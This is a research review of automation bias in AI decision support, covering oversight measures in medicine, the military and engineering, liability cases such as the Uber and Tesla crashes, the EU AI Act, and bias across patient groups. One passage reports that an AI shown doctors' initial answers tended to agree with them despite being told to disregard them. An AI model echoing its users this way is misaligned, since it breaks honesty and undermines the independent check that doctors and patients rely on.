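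Explanations help people catch AI errors when checking the explanation is much easier than doing the task. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, showed this in five maze experiments with 731 online participants. A simulated AI that was right 80% of the time suggested which of four exits was correct. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall.

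The highlighted route clearly reduced how often people accepted wrong answers in the largest mazes, which were tedious to solve alone, but not in the small and medium ones. Written directions ("left, up, right") were no better than no explanation, because following them was nearly as much work as solving the maze. When the route changed colour after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, though only 15 people tried this version.

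*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that the same principle explains most of the earlier research. Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from published studies and judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's answer in only five. In those five, people and AI together did better than either alone. The same was true in three others, but there a confidence score without an explanation worked as well. Because Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, their list supports the theory but doesn't really test it.

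Links to sources are another kind of explanation that people can check. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 physicians questions about skin diseases. The physicians first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with its sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

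The sources had a serious drawback, though. In 48 cases, the physician's first answer was right and the AI's was wrong. Physicians who thought none of the sources supported the AI kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases. Those who thought at least one source supported it kept theirs in only 8 of 23.

These numbers are small, and physicians who already found the AI's answer convincing may have been more willing to see support for it. Also, nobody saw the AI's answers without sources. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which explanations alone made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources were associated with less reliance on wrong ones. Sources probably help on balance, if people have time to read them and they say what the AI claims.

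### Confidence signals

A confidence signal shows people how likely the advice is to be right, so they can focus on doubtful cases. The best test is a trial that Qazi, Ali and colleagues reported in June 2026 in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*. Seventy-two physicians diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers had put serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases.

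Some of the physicians, chosen at random, also saw a reminder of ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmark tests and a rating of each recommendation, shown as a number and a traffic-light colour. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). For a rough comparison, planted errors had lowered scores by 11.6 points in the team's 2025 trial.

The rating probably accounted for most of the effect, because it can help a doctor see which recommendation to doubt, while the reminder is the same for every case. But the trial tested the two only together. The 7.6 points also cover all six cases, including those where ChatGPT was right, so they don't measure how many errors the physicians caught.

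The rating was the average of ratings by three other large language models from different families. The researchers had planted the errors, so there was no particular reason for the other models to share them. In ordinary use, the models may share ChatGPT's mistakes, just as two similar checking programs in engineering can make the same mistakes. As an invented example, if the rating flagged 90 of 100 planted errors but only 50 of 100 natural ones, the other 50 natural errors would get a green light, and doctors might check them less carefully than with no light at all.

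The signal at least takes little effort, since it needs three more model queries and a glance from the doctor. General warnings take even less but seem to help less. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated numbers from images. Some saw a permanent disclaimer, some saw the AI's uncertain words highlighted, and some got advice that only implied the answer. The review concludes that warnings change people's awareness more readily than their behaviour, and that making advice harder to use can reduce reliance on both good and bad advice.

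### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing means interrupting quick judgments so that people think a decision through. Doctors already used checklists and diagnostic "time-outs" for this purpose. With AI, the usual method is to make people commit to a judgment before they see the AI's advice, which gives them something to compare it with.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea on AI advice with 199 online participants, who looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI correctly identified that ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to answer first, click a button to see the suggestion, or wait 30 seconds for it. These three forcing designs worked about equally well.

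| Identifying the ingredient | No AI | Advice shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Correct overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Cognitive forcing more than tripled the share of correct answers on meals where the AI was wrong, but people without AI still did much better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that people did slightly worse when the AI was right (about 67% correct, compared with 72% when they saw the advice immediately).

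If those rough figures held elsewhere, cognitive forcing would improve overall accuracy only where the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. If the AI was wrong in 20 of 1,000 cases, people would get about 4 more of those 20 right, but about 49 more of the other 980 wrong. Cognitive forcing could still be worthwhile if following wrong advice is much more harmful than rejecting right advice, as it often is with an air strike.

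Participants also found the forcing designs more complex and tended to resist wrong advice best with the designs they liked and trusted least. An employer who chooses software by staff preference may therefore pick the wrong version.

A later trial by Everett and colleagues tested the order of advice with doctors. Those who saw the AI's analysis first did about as well overall as those who answered first, but scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

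This doesn't show that seeing the AI's answer first is safer. The AI alone scored higher on average than doctors without it, so anything that made doctors follow it more would tend to raise their scores. The trial included no planted errors, so it can't show which order better protects doctors from bad advice.

The study did reveal a problem with having doctors decide first. Doctors who did so pasted their answers into the AI along with the case, and the AI tended to agree with them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor answered first, but only 3% when the AI did. The researchers had instructed the AI to disregard the doctor's answers. A hospital could avoid the problem by having the AI analyse the case before it receives the doctor's opinion, and showing the doctor the result only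 after the doctor has answered.

People don't always keep an answer they committed to first. The physicians studied by Chanda and colleagues all answered first but still gave up 17 of their 48 right answers when the AI was wrong.

### Planted test errors

Managers can add known errors to the work that reviewers check and see who catches them. In security screening, software called Threat Image Projection adds fake weapons to X-ray images at unpredictable times and tells screeners at once whether they spotted them. The European Data Protection Supervisor's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) recommends similar tests for people who oversee automated decisions. The tests are meant to keep people alert by showing them errors more often and giving them feedback.

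Planted errors also make it easier to measure what share of errors a reviewer catches. A reviewer who handles 50 cases a day with a system that makes one error in 1,000 would need about 2,000 working days to see 100 real errors. With one planted error a day, they would see 100 planted errors in 100 days. If they caught 70, their employer could estimate that they catch between about 60% and 79% of errors of that kind.

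How often people agree with an AI is a poor measure of whether they catch its errors. EDPS cites an audit that found Spanish police followed 95% of the recommendations of VioGén, a system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. That could mean that the officers didn't check the recommendations, or that VioGén was usually right.

EDPS's guidance suggests planting errors but gives no figures on whether this helps reviewers catch real ones. Reviewers may learn to recognise the planted errors, or become so suspicious that they reject good advice. Someone must also remove every planted error before anyone acts on it, so the method is risky on a live hospital ward, and using it on a live list of military targets would be reckless.

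### Handing uncertain cases to a person

Rajpurkar proposes letting AI settle the cases it is confident about, which would give people more time for the rest. Everett and colleagues cite a 2020 method that trains an AI to do best where pathologists are weakest and to recognize when to ask them. The nearest example in real care is the Swedish screening trial, but it sorted cases by risk rather than uncertainty, and a radiologist still saw every image.

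Having an AI hand only some cases to a human reviewer helps only if those cases include enough of the AI's errors. Suppose, with invented figures and ignoring right answers that the reviewer overturns, that an AI makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases. A busy reviewer who sees every case catches 30% of the errors, leaving 35. If the AI instead hands over 200 cases containing 35 of the errors, and the reviewer has time to catch 60% of those, 29 errors remain in total. But if the AI is often confidently wrong and the 200 cases contain only 10 of the errors, 44 remain. Regularly checking a random sample of the cases the AI was confident about would reveal this problem, although sometimes only after it had done harm.

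The EDPS warns that a system may detect its own uncertainty and still carry on unless its designers have given it a way to stop or ask for help. The person must also be ready to take over. A doctor can take over a scan waiting in a queue, but a driver has little chance of preventing a crash if the car hands back control only a second before.

### Caseload limits and training

A caseload limit gives reviewers enough time to check each case properly. If a proper check takes ten minutes, one reviewer can do 42 in a seven-hour day. When 84 cases arrive, the employer can add a reviewer, leave some cases for the next day or accept five-minute checks. The main cost of a caseload limit is paying for staff.

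The argument for a limit is based more on this arithmetic than on experiments, which have had mixed results on whether time pressure makes people rely more on machines. More time also won't help people who aren't allowed to disagree with the machine. EDPS describes Polish employment offices where advisers could officially override a program that sorted job seekers into categories, but the advisers had too many cases and too little training, and some managers discouraged or forbade overrides.

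Planted errors lowered physicians' scores in the 2025 trial even though they had been trained. The 2026 trial required physicians to have at least 10 hours of training, according to its registration on ClinicalTrialsFinder, and the confidence signals still improved their results. Neither trial compared trained physicians with untrained ones, so training may have helped too.

The content of the training probably matters. EDPS recommends showing people cases in which the system failed, and says that research has found this can reduce automation bias. Liu, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, suggest giving medical students AI-generated lists of diagnoses that include plausible but physiologically inconsistent options. They also recommend that trainee doctors explain their own reasoning to a supervisor before reading the AI's. Both proposals are sensible,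 but the review doesn't measure how well they work.

### Comparing the measures

| Measure | Error it addresses | Evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanations | Following wrong advice | Laboratory only: no clear protection in 457 clinicians, but a benefit in hard mazes | Often as hard to check as the task itself |
| Links to sources | Following wrong advice | Laboratory only: 46 physicians did better with AI and sources together | A source may seem to support a wrong answer |
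| Confidence signals | Following wrong advice | Laboratory only: 7.6 points higher in 72 physicians | Other models may share the error |
| Deciding first | Following wrong advice | Laboratory only: 199 online participants, plus a trial of 70 doctors without planted errors | People may also reject right advice |
| Planted errors | Checking too little | Practice in security screening, and official guidance | Fakes may be recognisable, or escape into real decisions |
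| Handing over uncertain cases | Spreading attention too thinly | A related method worked in Swedish breast screening | Nobody may see confident errors |
| Caseload limits | Rushed checks | Guidance and arithmetic; mixed experiments on time pressure | Extra time doesn't supply missing evidence |
| Training | Not knowing how the AI fails | Laboratory only: trained physicians still made errors | Little evidence on which training works |

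A hospital that wanted to start now could reasonably combine confidence signals with planted errors in practice cases. It would learn whether its doctors respond to the signals, but not whether the signals detect mistakes the AI makes on its own.

### From doctors to soldiers and engineers

Wrong advice misled hospital clinicians, skin specialists and volunteers looking at photographs of food, so it would probably mislead soldiers and engineers too. But the size of each measure's effect probably won't carry over. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about a mammogram experiment with a simulated AI that was often wrong, and it also applies to the 2026 trial, in which half the recommendations contained errors.

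For soldiers, what they can check makes the biggest difference. Three models that all read the outdated database entry for the school in Minab could have agreed that it was a military site and given it a green light. Deciding first would have helped little if the officer had only the same entry. A link to a dated satellite image would have been more useful, because an officer could have seen the fence and the separate entrance. West Point cadets changed their answers more often for an adviser described as well tested, which suggests that future officers respond to information about reliability. But most of these measures are too slow when a missile crew has less than a minute, so commanders have to settle beforehand when the crew may fire.

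Engineers can more easily form their own judgment first, because they usually have time to estimate the load on a critical beam before opening the AI's report. They can also ask for explanations that are easy to check, such as a mark on the drawing where a brace is missing. A report that lists no problems is harder to check, because it contains no claim to explain or trace to a source. To test for missed problems, a firm could plant faults in copies of old drawings and see whether the software and the firm's engineers find them. Programmers could run this test thousands of times with code, but a firm that designs four unusual footbridges a year would learn much more slowly.

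## Who bears the harm and the blame when a person approves wrong AI advice?

When a person approves an AI system's mistake, that person often gets the blame, even if others designed the system and the person's job. Courts sometimes hold others responsible too, as a Florida jury did in 2025 when it found Tesla partly responsible for a fatal crash. The harm falls on patients, occupants and civilians, whose chances of redress vary greatly.

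### The safety driver in Tempe

On March 18, 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez sat in the driver's seat as a human on the loop, there to take over if the system failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 110 metres away, but never recognised her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed the system not to brake hard in such an emergency and had switched off Volvo's built-in automatic braking. The company relied instead on Vasquez, who was looking down towards her phone until about a second before the crash.

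The NTSB named the vehicle operator's distraction as the probable cause of the crash. It also called such distraction a typical effect of automation complacency and listed Uber's failure to address that risk as a contributing factor.

Criminal law treated Uber and its backup driver, Vasquez, very differently. In 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, according to Wamsley's *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Vasquez was charged with negligent homicide, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber shared the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

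Elish (2019) uses this crash in *Moral Crumple Zones* to illustrate a wider pattern. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a person with limited control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the system's reputation. Elish notes that within days of the Tempe crash, the police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges.

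Rules can place the blame on the person. Elish explains that US regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the pilot then fails to recover, as happened on Air France 447, the autopilot has met its standard and only the pilot can be considered at fault.

The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften the impact, so it is fair to give Vasquez some of the blame. But Uber had given her a monotonous job, left her to do it alone and removed a backup that might have stopped the car.

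Operators don't always take the blame. Elish points out that the Therac-25 overdoses became public nearly two years after the first one, by which time investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer.

### A jury divides the fault

On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 mph and hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

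Tesla argued that McGee alone was to blame. Stempel (2025) reported that the judge let the case go to trial partly because McGee testified that he had expected Autopilot to avoid the collision. The judge also thought that drivers might struggle to find Autopilot's risks in an owner's manual that they had to read on the car's touchscreen.

In August 2025, the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33%, according to Marquette University Law School (2025). Tesla's share of the compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that the judge upheld the verdict in February 2026.

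Tesla has appealed, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief against the verdict, lists the appeal as pending. In July, Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. If that means three times Tesla's own share of the compensation, the limit would be about $128 million. The states argue that excessive damages discourage useful innovation.

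The Uber and Tesla cases are only partly comparable. Vasquez faced a criminal court, which decides whether each defendant is guilty, while Tesla faced a civil jury, which can divide fault by percentage. Uber also paid a civil settlement. But the Florida jury could consider what Tesla had led drivers to expect, whereas no jury got to consider Uber's decisions because Vasquez pleaded guilty.

### Can nobody be responsible?

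Some philosophers worry that nobody might be to blame for an AI's actions. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a machine that keeps learning can't fully do either, so it seems unfair to blame them, and the machine can't take the blame itself. Sparrow's argument against autonomous weapons relies on a similar gap.

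Critics reply that responsibility doesn't require such detailed control. Johannes Himmelreich argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019) that a commander can be responsible for deaths caused by an autonomous weapon because the commander decided to use it. Similarly, a dog owner who lets an aggressive dog loose in a playground is responsible for the bites, even without knowing which child it will bite. Daniel Tigard adds in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that people hold each other responsible in several ways, such as demanding an explanation or expecting someone to put things right, and can still do so when a machine is involved.

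The critics have the better argument about decision support, because a person approves each recommendation and other people chose the software, the workload and the data. The harder problem is that each of these people contributed only a little. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, whom Elish cites, calls this "the problem of many hands". In the Minab strike, for example, blame could fall on those who left the database entry uncorrected, those who bypassed the warnings or those who approved the target.

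### How liability can push doctors both ways

A doctor who fears a lawsuit has reasons both to follow an AI and to ignore it.

Bernstein and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists*, asked more than 1,300 US adults to judge a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In the brain-bleed case, 73% sided with the patient when an AI had detected the bleed, 50% when the AI had also missed it, and 56% when no AI was used. The lung-cancer case showed the same pattern.

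A radiologist who knows this may decide never to overrule a flag. In the earlier screening example, that would mean recalling all 108 flagged women, 99 of whom are healthy. Jurors see only the case that went wrong, so they may not realise how often the radiologist was right to dismiss a flag.

Doctors face pressure to ignore AI because courts judge negligence largely by whether a doctor gave the standard treatment. Price, Gerke and Cohen argued in *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that this encourages doctors to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway. If the AI recommends an unusual dose, a doctor who gives the usual one is legally safer, even if the AI is more likely to be right.

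An earlier experiment supports only part of this. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave 2,000 US adults cases in which a patient came to harm. Accepting an AI's advice to give standard care protected the doctor from blame, but giving standard care when the AI had advised unusual care did not bring similar protection.

In both studies, people read short descriptions without hearing expert witnesses or deliberating with others. Real juries might decide differently. But doctors have to guess what a jury would do, and these results give them little reason to think that using their own judgment is safe.

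### Shifting duties to developers and deployers

Liability could instead fall on whoever can prevent the error most cheaply. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* proposes duties for developers, who make the AI, and deployers, such as hospitals, that use it. Deployers would have to design the reviewer's job around human limits and train people on how the system fails. Developers would have to show that their systems are robust and that people can oversee them. Both would have to monitor the system in use and report failures.

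Htin bases these duties on a test from US negligence law, the Learned Hand formula. A party is negligent if it skips a precaution whose burden *B* is less than the probability of harm *P* times the size of the loss *L*:

*B* < *P* × *L*.

Suppose a hospital could add confidence signals to its diagnostic AI for $100,000 a year, and they would prevent four errors that each cause $50,000 of harm. (These figures are invented.) The hospital would be negligent not to add them, because the expected harm of $200,000 is more than the $100,000 it would save.

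If an AI detects patterns that people can't see in a scan, a doctor can't verify its conclusion, however hard they try. Htin argues that negligence law then has no sensible standard to apply to the doctor, so the developer should be held responsible for the tool.

When an AI causes harm that nobody can explain, Htin would presume the developer was negligent unless it could show that it had followed a recognised risk-management process. This would help patients, who can rarely examine the software. But it might also reward paperwork, since a company can document every step and still sell a tool whose errors doctors don't notice. Evidence of how many errors users catch in realistic tests would be a better defence.

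The EU has adopted a related idea in its revised Product Liability Directive, which treats software as a product and covers products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. A court can presume a defect or its link to the harm if the victim shows that it is likely and the case is so technically complex that proving it would be excessively difficult. The company can present evidence against the presumption. The directive makes it easier to sue manufacturers, but it doesn't deal with a hospital that gives its reviewers four seconds per scan.

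### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. BAUER GROUP's *Human Oversight*, a company's compliance page, lists what the overseers must be able to do:

1. Understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it.
2. Remain aware of automation bias, which the law mentions by name.
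3. Interpret the output correctly.
4. Decide not to use the system, or override its output.
5. Stop it safely.

According to Lauber-Rönsberg's summary in the report by Langer and colleagues, the developer decides which oversight measures are appropriate and builds them in or describes them in the instructions. The deployer must then assign capable people to carry them out.

Awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard. Skitka warned the students, and the physicians in the 2025 trial had AI training, but both groups still followed wrong advice. Developers must make overseers aware of the bias, but they do not control how many cases a hospital gives those overseers.

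These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed them, Cooley reports. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and recruitment, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*. The second group includes medical devices and originally had a deadline of August 2027, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation.

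The Act will probably cover the radiologist's software from 2028. It excludes AI used exclusively for military purposes, so it will not cover the officer's targeting software. The engineer's bridge-checking program probably falls outside both high-risk groups because it is neither part of a regulated product nor used to run critical infrastructure.

### Do oversight rules make matters worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 oversight policies and argued that they ask too much of people and legitimize faulty systems. An agency can answer any criticism of its algorithm by pointing out that an official makes the final decision, and can blame that official if something goes wrong.

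Green would require an agency to justify using the algorithm at all and to present evidence that its proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan before the agency adopted it.

Sterz and colleagues accept much of this criticism but consider the evidence mixed, because operators do sometimes catch errors. Removing the reviewer might force an agency to be honest about how much it relies on the algorithm, but it would not fix the algorithm, and people would lose whatever protection the reviewer provided.

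Whether Green is right about Article 14 depends on what regulators accept as proof of compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments that measure whether oversight works. A hospital could pass a checklist by showing that its software has an override button and that its radiologists attended a course. If that is enough, Green is right. If regulators ask what share of errors the radiologists catch, Article 14 would require much of the evidence Green wants.

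### Some groups suffer more errors

A system can be accurate on average and still fail some groups of people much more often. The best-known medical example is an older algorithm that US hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex health needs. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer et al., 2019) compared Black and white patients with the same risk score. At the score where patients automatically qualified for the extra help, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than white patients.

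The algorithm predicted each patient's future medical costs as a stand-in for how ill they would be. It didn't use race, but the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the algorithm rated Black patients as less needy. Correcting this would have raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

Doctors could also consider patients' needs when deciding whom to enrol. Obermeyer and colleagues found that the doctors corrected only a small part of the bias, far less than choosing a better outcome to predict would have. A doctor who sees one patient at a time can't easily notice that a score is too low for a whole group.

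Newer systems have similar problems. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yang and colleagues found that AI models reading chest X-rays missed disease more often in marginalised groups, such as Black women, and that the gaps were larger than among radiologists. In *Sociodemographic biases in medical decision making by large language models* (2025), Omar and colleagues gave nine language models 1,000 emergency cases, changing how the patient was described but not the symptoms. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as wealthy, and mental health assessments more often for some LGBTQ patients. Models have improved since then, but higher average accuracy doesn't guarantee smaller gaps between groups.

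### Do human reviewers narrow the gaps?

Reviewers can widen a gap even when the AI treats everyone equally. Suppose an AI is wrong for 10% of patients in each of two groups. If doctors catch 60% of its errors in one group and 30% in the other, the final error rates are 4% and 7%. (These rates are invented, and ignore right answers that the doctors overturn.)

In *Deep learning-aided decision support for diagnosis of skin disease across skin tones* (2024), Groh and colleagues asked hundreds of doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, with help from an AI that was about equally accurate on light and dark skin. The AI made the doctors more accurate overall, but it widened the accuracy gap between light and dark skin for general practitioners, who benefited more from its advice when the patient had light skin.

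Reviewers may also follow advice more readily when it matches a stereotype, which Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call "selective adherence" in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands in which people saw negative predictions about teachers and decided what to do about the teachers' jobs. In the second, which had 904 participants, people were more likely to follow a negative prediction if the teacher belonged to an ethnic minority. It made no clear difference whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert.

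In the third experiment, 1,345 civil servants showed no such pattern. They took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm to investigate childcare benefits. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made civil servants more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the experiment can't confirm it, and the alertness may fade.

In *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) found a similar problem when they asked online participants to estimate how likely criminal defendants were to break the terms of their release. An algorithm's risk scores raised the participants' estimates for Black defendants and lowered them for white defendants.

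An organisation can't assume that reviewers remove bias, though these studies don't show that they always add it. To find out which its own reviewers do, it has to compare how often they overrule the AI for each group, and how often they are right to do so.

### Who can contest an error?

People can contest an error more easily when they can compare it with something. In 2020, the UK exams regulator used a statistical algorithm (not AI) to set school grades. About 40% of students got lower grades than their teachers had predicted, and disadvantaged students suffered most, according to EDPS. An outside advisory group had no power to change the algorithm. But the students knew what their teachers had predicted, and after widespread protests the government abandoned the algorithm's grades within days.

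A patient rarely has such a comparison. A woman whose radiologist and AI both missed her cancer may learn of the error only when she becomes ill. She can then request her records, complain to the hospital or a medical board, and sue. To show that the AI contributed, she would need a record of what it displayed, and the hospital or the software company may have the only copy. In the Florida case, the judge sanctioned Tesla after an independent researcher recovered crash data that the company had told the victims didn't exist.

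European data protection law gives people some rights against decisions made solely by automated means, often including the right to have a person intervene. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. Companies may therefore be unable to avoid these rules by having an employee approve whatever the score indicates. The European Data Protection Supervisor similarly advises organisations to treat a system as automated if its operators rely heavily on its recommendations.

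Someone who lives in a badly designed building is better off in some ways. The engineer's seal identifies a responsible person, and investigators can examine the drawings and the structure. The occupants can sue the engineer's firm or complain to a licensing board. But they usually can't detect a weak beam before it fails, and many US states bar claims a fixed number of years after construction ends, even if the defect is still hidden.

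A civilian in a war zone has the fewest options for redress. The US Foreign Claims Act lets people abroad seek compensation for some harm caused by American forces, but not for harm from combat. Congress has allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $3 million a year on voluntary payments to civilians. The payments are not an admission of fault, and families can't demand them. Filing a claim may achieve nothing, as Barakat found after the 2019 strike in Syria. The families of the children killed in Minab can't read the Pentagon's inquiry.
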